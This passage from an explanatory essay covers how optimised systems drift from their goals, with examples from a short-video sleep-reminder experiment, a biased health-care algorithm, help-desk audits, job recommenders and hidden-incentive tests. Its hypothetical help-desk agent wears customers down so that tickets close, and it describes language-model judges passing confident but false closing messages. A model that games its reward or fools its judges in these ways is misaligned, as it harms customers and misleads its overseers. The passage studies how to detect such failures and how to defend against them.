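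Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from each group. About 18% of the treatment group received a reminder, against 2% of the control group. During the campaign, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treatment group, and total use was 2.18% higher. These averages include users who never received a reminder. Among users who received one because of the boost, late-night use increased by an estimated 93%.

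Late-night use was still 3.6% higher eight weeks after the campaign. Total use was 0.8% to 1% higher for six weeks, though those estimates are less certain. After that, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero.

The campaign failed at its goal, since late-night use went up. It also changed the mix of videos in people's feeds, which was a side effect because nobody had set out to do it. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of gaming videos was 3.9% higher in the treatment group than in the control group (about 4.07% of the feed instead of 3.92%). The share of anime was 2.5% higher, while the shares of videos about books and cars were 2.4% and 1.8% lower.

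Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the reminders. In their account, it had been showing some users too few celebrity videos to detect that those users liked them. The boost produced new data, which changed what the recommender showed. In support of this, the kinds of video that gained the most tended to be ones celebrity fans already watched. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, did not change.

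Random assignment makes it very likely that the campaign caused the extra use, but the explanation for it is less certain. The share of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6% after the campaign, much less than the share of gaming videos did. If the explanation is right, the feed should also change most for people who had previously seen a moderate number of celebrity videos. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. People who stay up later may also make it a habit and watch different things at night, which would change their feeds too.

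The recommender learns from all its users together, so the treatment group's behaviour could have changed what the control group saw. That would make the measured effects too small. The study also didn't measure sleep or well-being, so it can't show whether the extra viewing left people worse off.

The experiment also shows how comparing with the start can mislead. By the eighth week after the campaign, total use was about 24% lower than during the campaign in the treatment group and about 23% lower in the control group, probably in part because the sample included only people who were active on the first day. Without a control group, the platform might have concluded that the reminders had worked after a delay.

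### Does everything have side effects?

One might object that the term "side effect" is meaningless because every action changes the world in countless ways. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) treat this as the fundamental challenge of building a low-impact AI. In their example, an AI gives a fickle voter apricots instead of biscuits for breakfast, which leads the voter to change sides and decides a very close election.

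They propose counting only important changes that somebody could have predicted. Nobody could have known which way the apricots would push the election, and many other small things could have decided it. We should therefore compare how likely various outcomes are with and without the AI, not two particular histories. The sleep experiment made a similar comparison. Any one user might have stayed up because of a noisy neighbour or a good film, but such reasons largely cancel out between two groups of 100,000.

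Deciding which changes are important is harder. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest describing the world by millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange, and requiring the AI to leave them roughly as they would have been otherwise. But the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. Naiff and Goel describe an AI whose actions shift the Earth very slightly, which over a billion years alters the orbits of the planets. Measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would be a much smaller change than this.

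People therefore have to choose which outcomes to track, and they may disagree. "This system has side effects" is true of any system, so the objection is correct on that point. But the claim that the sleep campaign reduced the share of book videos by 2.4%, compared with the ordinary ranking, could have proved false.

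## Testing whether a running loop still tracks its goal

The short-video platform had left 90% of its users on the ordinary ranking, and by comparing the two groups it learned that its sleep reminders kept people up. Comparisons like this can test for tracking, which means that the signal and the goal change together while the loop is running. But an experiment that compares two feeds by clicks can't show that clicks were the wrong thing to measure. Even if clicks were once a good measure of what users wanted, they may not be after a year of optimisation.

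### Was the right thing measured?

A measure has construct validity if it captures the concept, or construct, that people use it to represent. It should agree with other good measures of the same concept (convergent validity) and shouldn't mainly capture something else (discriminant validity). For example, a depression questionnaire should track depression more closely than it tracks anxiety. To check a deployed system, an auditor writes down what the signal is supposed to represent, finds a more direct measure of it, and compares the two, overall and for different groups of people.

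*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) audited a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to find patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Its stated purpose was to identify people with complex health needs, but the developers had trained it to predict how much each patient's care would cost. Costs are easy to find in insurance claims, and sicker patients generally cost more to treat.

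The researchers had scores, bills, diagnoses and test results for 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients of a large academic hospital. The algorithm looked fair when judged by cost. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost $35,541 a year for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8.

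Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions, probably because of barriers to care and the way the health system treated them. Predicting cost accurately therefore meant underestimating Black patients' need relative to white patients', even though the algorithm had no data on race. In a simulation, the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off. This raised the proportion of automatically selected patients who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

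Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health too, since people who rarely see a doctor get fewer of them. So the researchers compared blood pressure, blood sugar and other test results, which were also worse for Black patients at a given score. They also had to rule out a large effect of the programme itself, because if it had quickly made its patients healthier, later tests would have understated how ill those patients were when the algorithm scored them.

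Doctors who saw the scores corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Enrolling people at random from those with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the worst predicted health in each score band, 26.9%.

The manufacturer confirmed the bias in its own records of 3.7 million patients, then worked with the researchers to test a version that predicted a combination of health and cost. Changing the measure reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84%, from 48,772 chronic conditions to 7,758.

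A model can also get better at predicting the signal while serving the goal less well. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to this case and trained two models to predict cost. One used only patients' current health, and the other added their past medical spending and demographic details. The simpler model found more of the high-need patients, whatever the size of the programme, presumably because past spending reflects the same unequal access to care that makes cost a poor measure of need.

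An audit like this needs something better to compare the signal with. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a hospital could assess patients' needs in detail if it paid for the work, but that nobody can observe all the crimes people commit. For crime, an auditor can only compare one proxy with another. *Measurement and Fairness* (2019) warns that agreement with a poorly validated measure can create a false sense of security.

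Even without a direct measure of the goal, an auditor can check whether a model mainly predicts something it shouldn't. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, proposes the following test:

1. Choose one or more acceptable outcomes, such as law students' grades, and an unacceptable one, such as their race.
2. Convert the model's scores into the best available probabilities for each outcome, using separate data.
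3. Test whether the model's errors are larger for the unacceptable outcome than for the acceptable ones.

A pass is evidence that the model predicts the acceptable outcomes better. Failing to pass is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. When Coston tried this on models that predicted law school grades, the models passed for gender but not for race, and even a model trained to hide race did not pass for race.

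The result for race is hard to interpret because 93% of the people in the data were white. A model that gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would have an average squared error of only 0.07. For an even split, such as being above or below the median grade, giving everyone a 50% chance has an error of 0.25. A model could therefore appear to predict race better than grades just because race varied less in the data.

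Checks of construct validity also test a measure only at one moment. A hospital could switch its measure from cost to diagnosed conditions and pass an audit, then find that its doctors had started diagnosing more conditions to get their patients extra nurses.

### Does the signal still mean what it did?

A firm can find out by regularly checking a random sample of cases with a better but more expensive measure. On the help desk, this could work as follows:

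1. Each month, draw a random sample of the tickets that the software has marked as closed.
2. Phone the customers to ask whether the problem was solved, and check that any refund they were promised has arrived.
3. Keep the results away from the training program and out of anybody's bonus.
4. Compare the share of truly solved tickets with the share in an earlier month.

The third step keeps the audit independent of the loop, much as hidden tests do for coding agents. OpenAI's launch test of GPT-4o lacked this independence.

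Suppose 90% of closed tickets used to be truly solved, and the firm wants to notice if this falls to 80%. It will accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of this size. The number of cases it needs from each month is

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is 0.9, p₂ is 0.8, and p̄ is their average, 0.85. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit on false alarms in a two-sided test, and the 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detection. The answer is 199, so the firm needs to audit about 200 tickets in each month.

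With samples of that size, a difference of about 7 percentage points or more is statistically significant. If the true fall is 10 points, the measured fall will be smaller than 7 points by chance about one time in five.

The number of tickets to audit depends heavily on the size of the fall and hardly at all on whether the desk handles 10,000 tickets a month or 10 million. Detecting a fall from 90% to 85% in the share of closed tickets that were truly solved takes about 690 audited tickets from each month. Larger falls take far fewer tickets to detect. In the earlier example of an agent that made customers give up, the share fell from 70 in 75 to 60 in 85, and about 45 audited tickets from each version would be enough.

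Audits have several weaknesses:

- Customers who gave up in frustration may not answer the phone, which makes the results look too good.
- A firm that runs this test every week will get two or three false alarms a year, so it should confirm a fall with a fresh sample before acting.
- A random sample contains few people from small groups. If the agent harms only 2% of customers, about four of them will be among 200 cases. An auditor who suspects this should take extra cases from that group.
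- An audit of solved tickets can't detect a specification gap, such as the one behind the repeated billing fault.

Firms can save money by asking a language model to judge the cases, but the judge may pass failures that sound like successes. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) measured these false passes in simulated customer service, where a program could check the true result in a database. A small model's false-pass rate was 17.3% with generic instructions and 11.5% with instructions refined against attempts whose outcomes were known. That is a drop of about a third, though the paper describes it as about half, and the difference is only three cases, so it could easily be chance.

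An audit can still work if the judge's rate of false passes is steady. If a judge passes every solved ticket and 17.3% of unsolved ones, a drop in the share of tickets solved from 90% to 80% lowers the pass rate from 91.7% to 83.5%. The firm could detect this with about 250 cases from each month, instead of the 200 it would need if there were no false passes.

The greater danger is that the judge's rate of false passes rises as the loop runs. If the agent learns to write confident closing messages, the judge may pass more of its failures. If the judge came to pass 59% of unsolved tickets, its overall pass rate would stay the same even if the share of tickets truly solved fell from 90% to 80%. People therefore need to recheck a random sample of the judge's passes each month, even if its verdicts play no part in training, because the style that makes customers stop writing may also make the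 judge more likely to pass unsolved tickets.

### Does raising the signal raise the goal?

An audit can show that fewer tickets are truly solved, but it can't show what would have happened without the latest changes, as a randomised holdout can. The firm randomly assigns some customers to an older version of the agent, keeps them there, and measures both closed tickets (the signal) and solved problems (the goal) in each group. If closed tickets rise among the other customers but solved problems don't, the signal has stopped tracking the goal.

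The firm could also train three agents to close tickets, one lightly, one moderately and one as hard as possible, and assign each to a random group of customers. This could reveal that progress towards the goal rises and then falls as optimisation increases, which a comparison of only two versions might miss.

Many goals take months to show up, so firms often use a surrogate, an early measure that stands in for a later result. Suppose a firm wants customers to stay for at least a year but asks how satisfied they are straight after a chat. The new agent in this invented example pleases people by promising refunds that don't always arrive:

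| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Customers satisfied after the chat | 50% | 70% |
| Satisfied customers who stay a year | 80% | 65% |
| Dissatisfied customers who stay a year | 60% | 60% |
| All customers who stay a year | 70% | 63.5% |

Under both agents, satisfied customers are more likely to stay than dissatisfied ones. The new agent satisfies more customers, yet fewer stay. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. An analyst who assumed that satisfied customers would stay as often as before would have predicted that retention would rise to 74%.

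In the 1980s, doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because people with such heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial reported in 1989 that two of the drugs increased deaths.

A surrogate is more trustworthy if past experiments that raised it also advanced the long-term goal. A correlation between the two among customers is weaker evidence, because it doesn't show what happens when somebody raises the surrogate on purpose. Even a good record from experiments covers only the kinds of change the firm has already tried. An optimiser searches for new ways to raise the surrogate, so the firm should still follow some customers for the full year.

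### Clicks, applications and hires

Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026), in *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, compared several possible signals for a service meant to help people find work. In June 2023, they and the French public employment service invited 150,000 job seekers to look at a list of ten vacancies. Each of the 30,973 who opened it had been randomly assigned to one of six recommenders.

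The reference recommender matched vacancies to what people said they wanted, such as an occupation, a wage and a maximum distance. The others learned from past behaviour. "Application" predicted which jobs people would apply for. VADORE.0 and XGBoost used different methods to predict hires, and VADORE.2 also used predicted applications and people's stated wishes. "Mix" combined the rankings of VADORE.2 and the reference recommender.

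The middle columns show differences from the reference. The last column shows each list's estimated value to job seekers, as a percentage of the maximum possible.

| Recommender | Extra clicks per 100 vacancies shown | Extra applications per 100 | Extra hires per 10,000 | Estimated value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | 1.28 | 0.38 | 0.73 | 83% |
| VADORE.2 | 1.17 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 91% |
| Mix | 1.14 | 0.22 | 1.06 | 73% |
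| XGBoost | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.01 | 61% |
| VADORE.0 | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 63% |
| Reference | – | – | – | 24% |

The Application design got the most clicks and applications, the Mix design got the most hires, and VADORE.2 had the highest estimated value. A service that optimised for clicks would therefore choose a different design from one that optimised for hires.

The differences in clicks between the reference and the other recommenders are well established, but the evidence on hires is weak. The gain for Mix was borderline even by a lenient 10% standard, and the experiment probably led to only a few dozen hires in total. If the true rates for Application and Mix were 1.15 and 1.48 hires per 10,000 vacancies shown, detecting the difference with the same error limits as in the ticket audit would take about 1.9 million vacancies shown for each design. The whole experiment showed 309,730.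 Services fall back on clicks because they can measure them precisely in a small experiment.

Hires are a proxy as well, because people care about which job they get. Bied and colleagues therefore estimated value with a model of job search. It assumes that people apply when the expected benefit outweighs the effort and the risk of rejection. The value of showing somebody a vacancy is then proportional to

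p × [−ln(1 − a)]

where a is the chance that the person applies and p is the chance that an application succeeds. When a is small, as it was here, this is almost the same as p × a, the chance that showing the vacancy leads to a hire. Clicks and applications leave out p. Two vacancies could attract equally many applications although one was ten times as likely to lead to a job.

The estimated values depend on the model's assumptions, and the researchers calculated p and a from the recommenders' own scores. The experiment also had no group without recommendations, so its results show how the designs compare but not whether any of them helped people find work.

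### When users affect each other

Holdouts can mislead when one person's treatment affects somebody else, which statisticians call interference. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and half of them get a new recommender. The half with the recommender fill 60 of the jobs, and the other half fill 40, so the recommender appears to raise people's chance of finding work from 8% to 12%. But if employers would have filled all 100 jobs anyway, the first group gained at the expense of the control group, and giving everyone the recommender would leave the chance at 10%.

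Recommenders can make such competition worse by sending many people to the same vacancy. Bied and colleagues deliberately left this out of their model, which ranks vacancies separately for each person. A service could limit how often it recommends each job and test the limit by randomising whole towns instead of individuals. This would capture competition within a town, but it would need many more participants because people in the same town have a lot in common. It would still miss competition from people who commute between towns.

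Shared training data can also make the comparison less clear, and may have done so in the sleep experiment. The older help-desk agent therefore has to stay frozen or learn only from its own customers.

### Is the system itself causing the drift?

Data also change for reasons unrelated to the system. Researchers call any such change drift. Fybish and Susnjak contrast an ageing population, which changes a hospital's patients whether or not the hospital uses predictions, with a patient-prioritising system that changes when people come to hospital.

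A frozen holdout gives a rough way to separate the effects of retraining from those of outside changes. Suppose a help desk keeps some customers on January's agent and retrains the agent for everyone else. By June, the share of closed tickets that are truly solved has fallen from 90% to 86% for the frozen agent and to 80% for the retrained one. Outside changes then account for about 4 points of the retrained agent's 10-point fall, and retraining accounts for about 6. This works only if retraining didn't also affect the customers in the holdout.

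Ordinary records often can't separate a prediction's effect on an outcome from the outcome's other causes. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) explains that a model usually makes the same prediction for everybody with the same features. Suppose a lender predicts a 20% risk of default for all applicants with four credit cards and 10% for all those with one, and charges the first group a higher interest rate. If more of the people with four cards default, the cards may be a sign of financial trouble, or the higher rate may have caused the defaults. The lender can't tell which from its records, because nobody with four cards got the lower rate.

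Randomising some predictions supplies the missing comparison. In the earlier lender example, the true default rate was 10% plus half the predicted risk. The lender could randomly assign similar borrowers a prediction of 15% or 20%, with the matching interest rate. About 17.5% of borrowers in the 15% group and 20% of those in the 20% group would default, so the lender could infer that each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point of real risk. Detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,800 borrowers in each group.

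Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that the effect of predictions on outcomes can sometimes be recovered without deliberate randomisation. This can work if the system sorts people into a few categories, because people just above and just below a cut-off are otherwise similar. With or without randomisation, the lender must have recorded its predictions as well as people's features and outcomes. The method also assumes that predictions change only the outcomes, so it doesn't cover borrowers who change their own features to get a better prediction, for example by closing a credit card.

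The CheckerBoard test, from Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues, in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2025), looks for a loop that changes which cases arrive. A news app could use it to find out whether predicting that readers want sport brings in more readers of that kind:

1. Divide readers into age bands. For a week, predict that every second band wants sport and that the others don't, whatever the real model would predict. Then swap the predictions, and keep swapping.
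2. Measure how the number of readers in each band changes during each week.
3. Test whether the changes differ between bands that got the sport prediction and bands that didn't.

A football tournament might bring in more readers, but the increase wouldn't move from one set of age bands to the other each time the app swapped its predictions.

In simulations, longer periods between swaps made weak effects easier to detect. The test gave false alarms in 0% to 20% of runs without the effect, although its threshold for significance was 1%. It also has to run before the loop settles, because a loop that no longer changes its data produces no drift to detect. Gower-Winter and colleagues tried the test only on artificial data and on real datasets to which they had added the effect.

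Both methods require some predictions that the operator doesn't believe. That may be acceptable for sports news, but a hospital can't tell doctors at random that patients are about to die. A lender would also need a good reason to charge similar people different rates.

When the system and the outside world both cause drift, Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe the data at time t as a mixture:

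Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) × D(θ) + αₜ × Pₜ

D(θ) is the data the model influences, Pₜ is data it doesn't affect, and αₜ is the share of data that comes from Pₜ. A larger αₜ weakens the feedback, which can help retraining settle. In the lender example, retraining was stable only if each point of predicted risk added less than one point of real risk. If half the data came from outside the loop, the limit would rise to two points.

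But the outside data can change too, which moves the target that retraining has to follow. Lee and Zrnic prove that retraining stays close to the target if it moves slowly but can end up far from it if it moves fast. Their formula can't be used to work out how much of the drift the system caused, so an operator would still need an experiment to estimate αₜ.

### What does the set-up reward?

The methods so far detect damage using data from a running system, but designers can also look for bad incentives before the system runs. One tool for this is the causal influence diagram, which Tom Everitt and colleagues have used to study the incentives of AI systems. The designer draws what the system decides, what it is rewarded for, and everything in between, with arrows from causes to effects. If a path leads from the decision through some quantity to the reward, the system could gain by changing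 that quantity.

For the help-desk agent, one path is the intended one:

reply → problem solved → customer stops writing → ticket closed

Another runs through the customer's patience:

reply → customer gives up → customer stops writing → ticket closed

Because of the second path, the set-up can reward an agent for exhausting customers, even if no agent has yet learned to do it. The firm could break the path by rewarding the agent only when a separate record confirms the repair or refund. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is or whether the agent can act on it. It may also leave out paths that the designer didn't know about or forgot to draw.

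The training method can add a path that a diagram of a single decision leaves out. Suppose a firm trains several agents only on immediate results, then copies the one with the most closed tickets at the end of each month. An agent that drives difficult customers to the phone line gets easier tickets for the rest of the month. Nobody trained it to plan ahead, but the monthly selection rewards it for changing which customers it gets later.

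In 2020, David Krueger and colleagues proposed simple tests for such hidden incentives, modelled on the unit tests that programmers use to check one part of a program. In a simplified version, a learner can take an extra point now, but it then loses two points in the next round. Its training objective counts only the current round, so it should always take the point. If it learns to leave the point, something in the training must be rewarding it for improving its future conditions.

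Krueger and colleagues found that this could happen when an outer process periodically copied the most successful learners. Holding back is harmless in the test, but the same incentive could lead a recommender to change its users' tastes. Their remedy was to keep moving learners between environments, so that each one faces conditions that others created. The help desk could rotate its agents between groups of customers every day. Passing such a test doesn't prove that a much larger system has no hidden incentive, because the test covers only one simple way to influence future data.

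### When a check fails

The response should depend on the cause. If the frozen agent has declined as much as the retrained one, the problem probably lies outside the loop, and retraining on recent data may be the solution. Halting updates would then make things worse. If the retrained agent has declined much more, the firm has several options, each of which fixes a different part of the loop:

- Halting updates stops the agent from getting worse through further training. It doesn't undo what the agent has already learned, and customers' habits or the agent's memory can go on changing.
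- Rolling back restores an earlier version of the model. The firm also has to remove the bad examples from its training data and memory, or the next update may bring the problem back. The earlier version may have had a milder form of the same fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.
- Capping optimisation, by early stopping or a penalty for moving far from a trusted version, makes sense if only the later stages of training did harm.
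- Replacing the signal is the proper repair when the original one measured the wrong thing, as in the health algorithm. The new signal needs its own audits, because nobody has yet seen what happens when the system optimises it.

It's best to decide in advance how to respond to each result. For example, a firm could commit to halting updates if the share of truly solved tickets falls below 85% in two samples in a row. Otherwise, managers whose results depend on closed tickets will have a reason to explain away the drop.

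After a failed check, a firm may also be tempted to adjust the system until it passes. Coston warns against this and advises reconsidering the prediction task and the choice of proxy instead. Suppose a test wrongly passes 5% of bad models. If a firm tries 20 bad versions with independent results, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Coston's method sets a stricter standard when people test several models, but they have to list the models beforehand.

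More generally, any check becomes another proxy once people use it as a target. For example, if the firm pays its managers according to the monthly audit, they may start phoning customers before the auditors do.

A check becomes less reliable the more strongly people select for high scores on it. Suppose a firm has 1,000 versions of its agent, and their audit scores are normally distributed. The top scorer will be about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. If the firm instead rejects the bottom half and chooses among the rest on grounds unrelated to the audit's errors, its choice will be about 0.8 standard deviations above the average. If those errors are also normally distributed, they will inflate the top scorer's result about four times as much. A check therefore stays useful for longer if the firm uses it only to block bad versions than if it uses it to pick the best one, provided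 the firm doesn't keep resubmitting versions until one passes.

It also helps to combine checks that are hard to fool with the same trick. A language-model judge may wrongly accept a confident message that a refund was sent, but checking the recipient's bank account would show whether it arrived.
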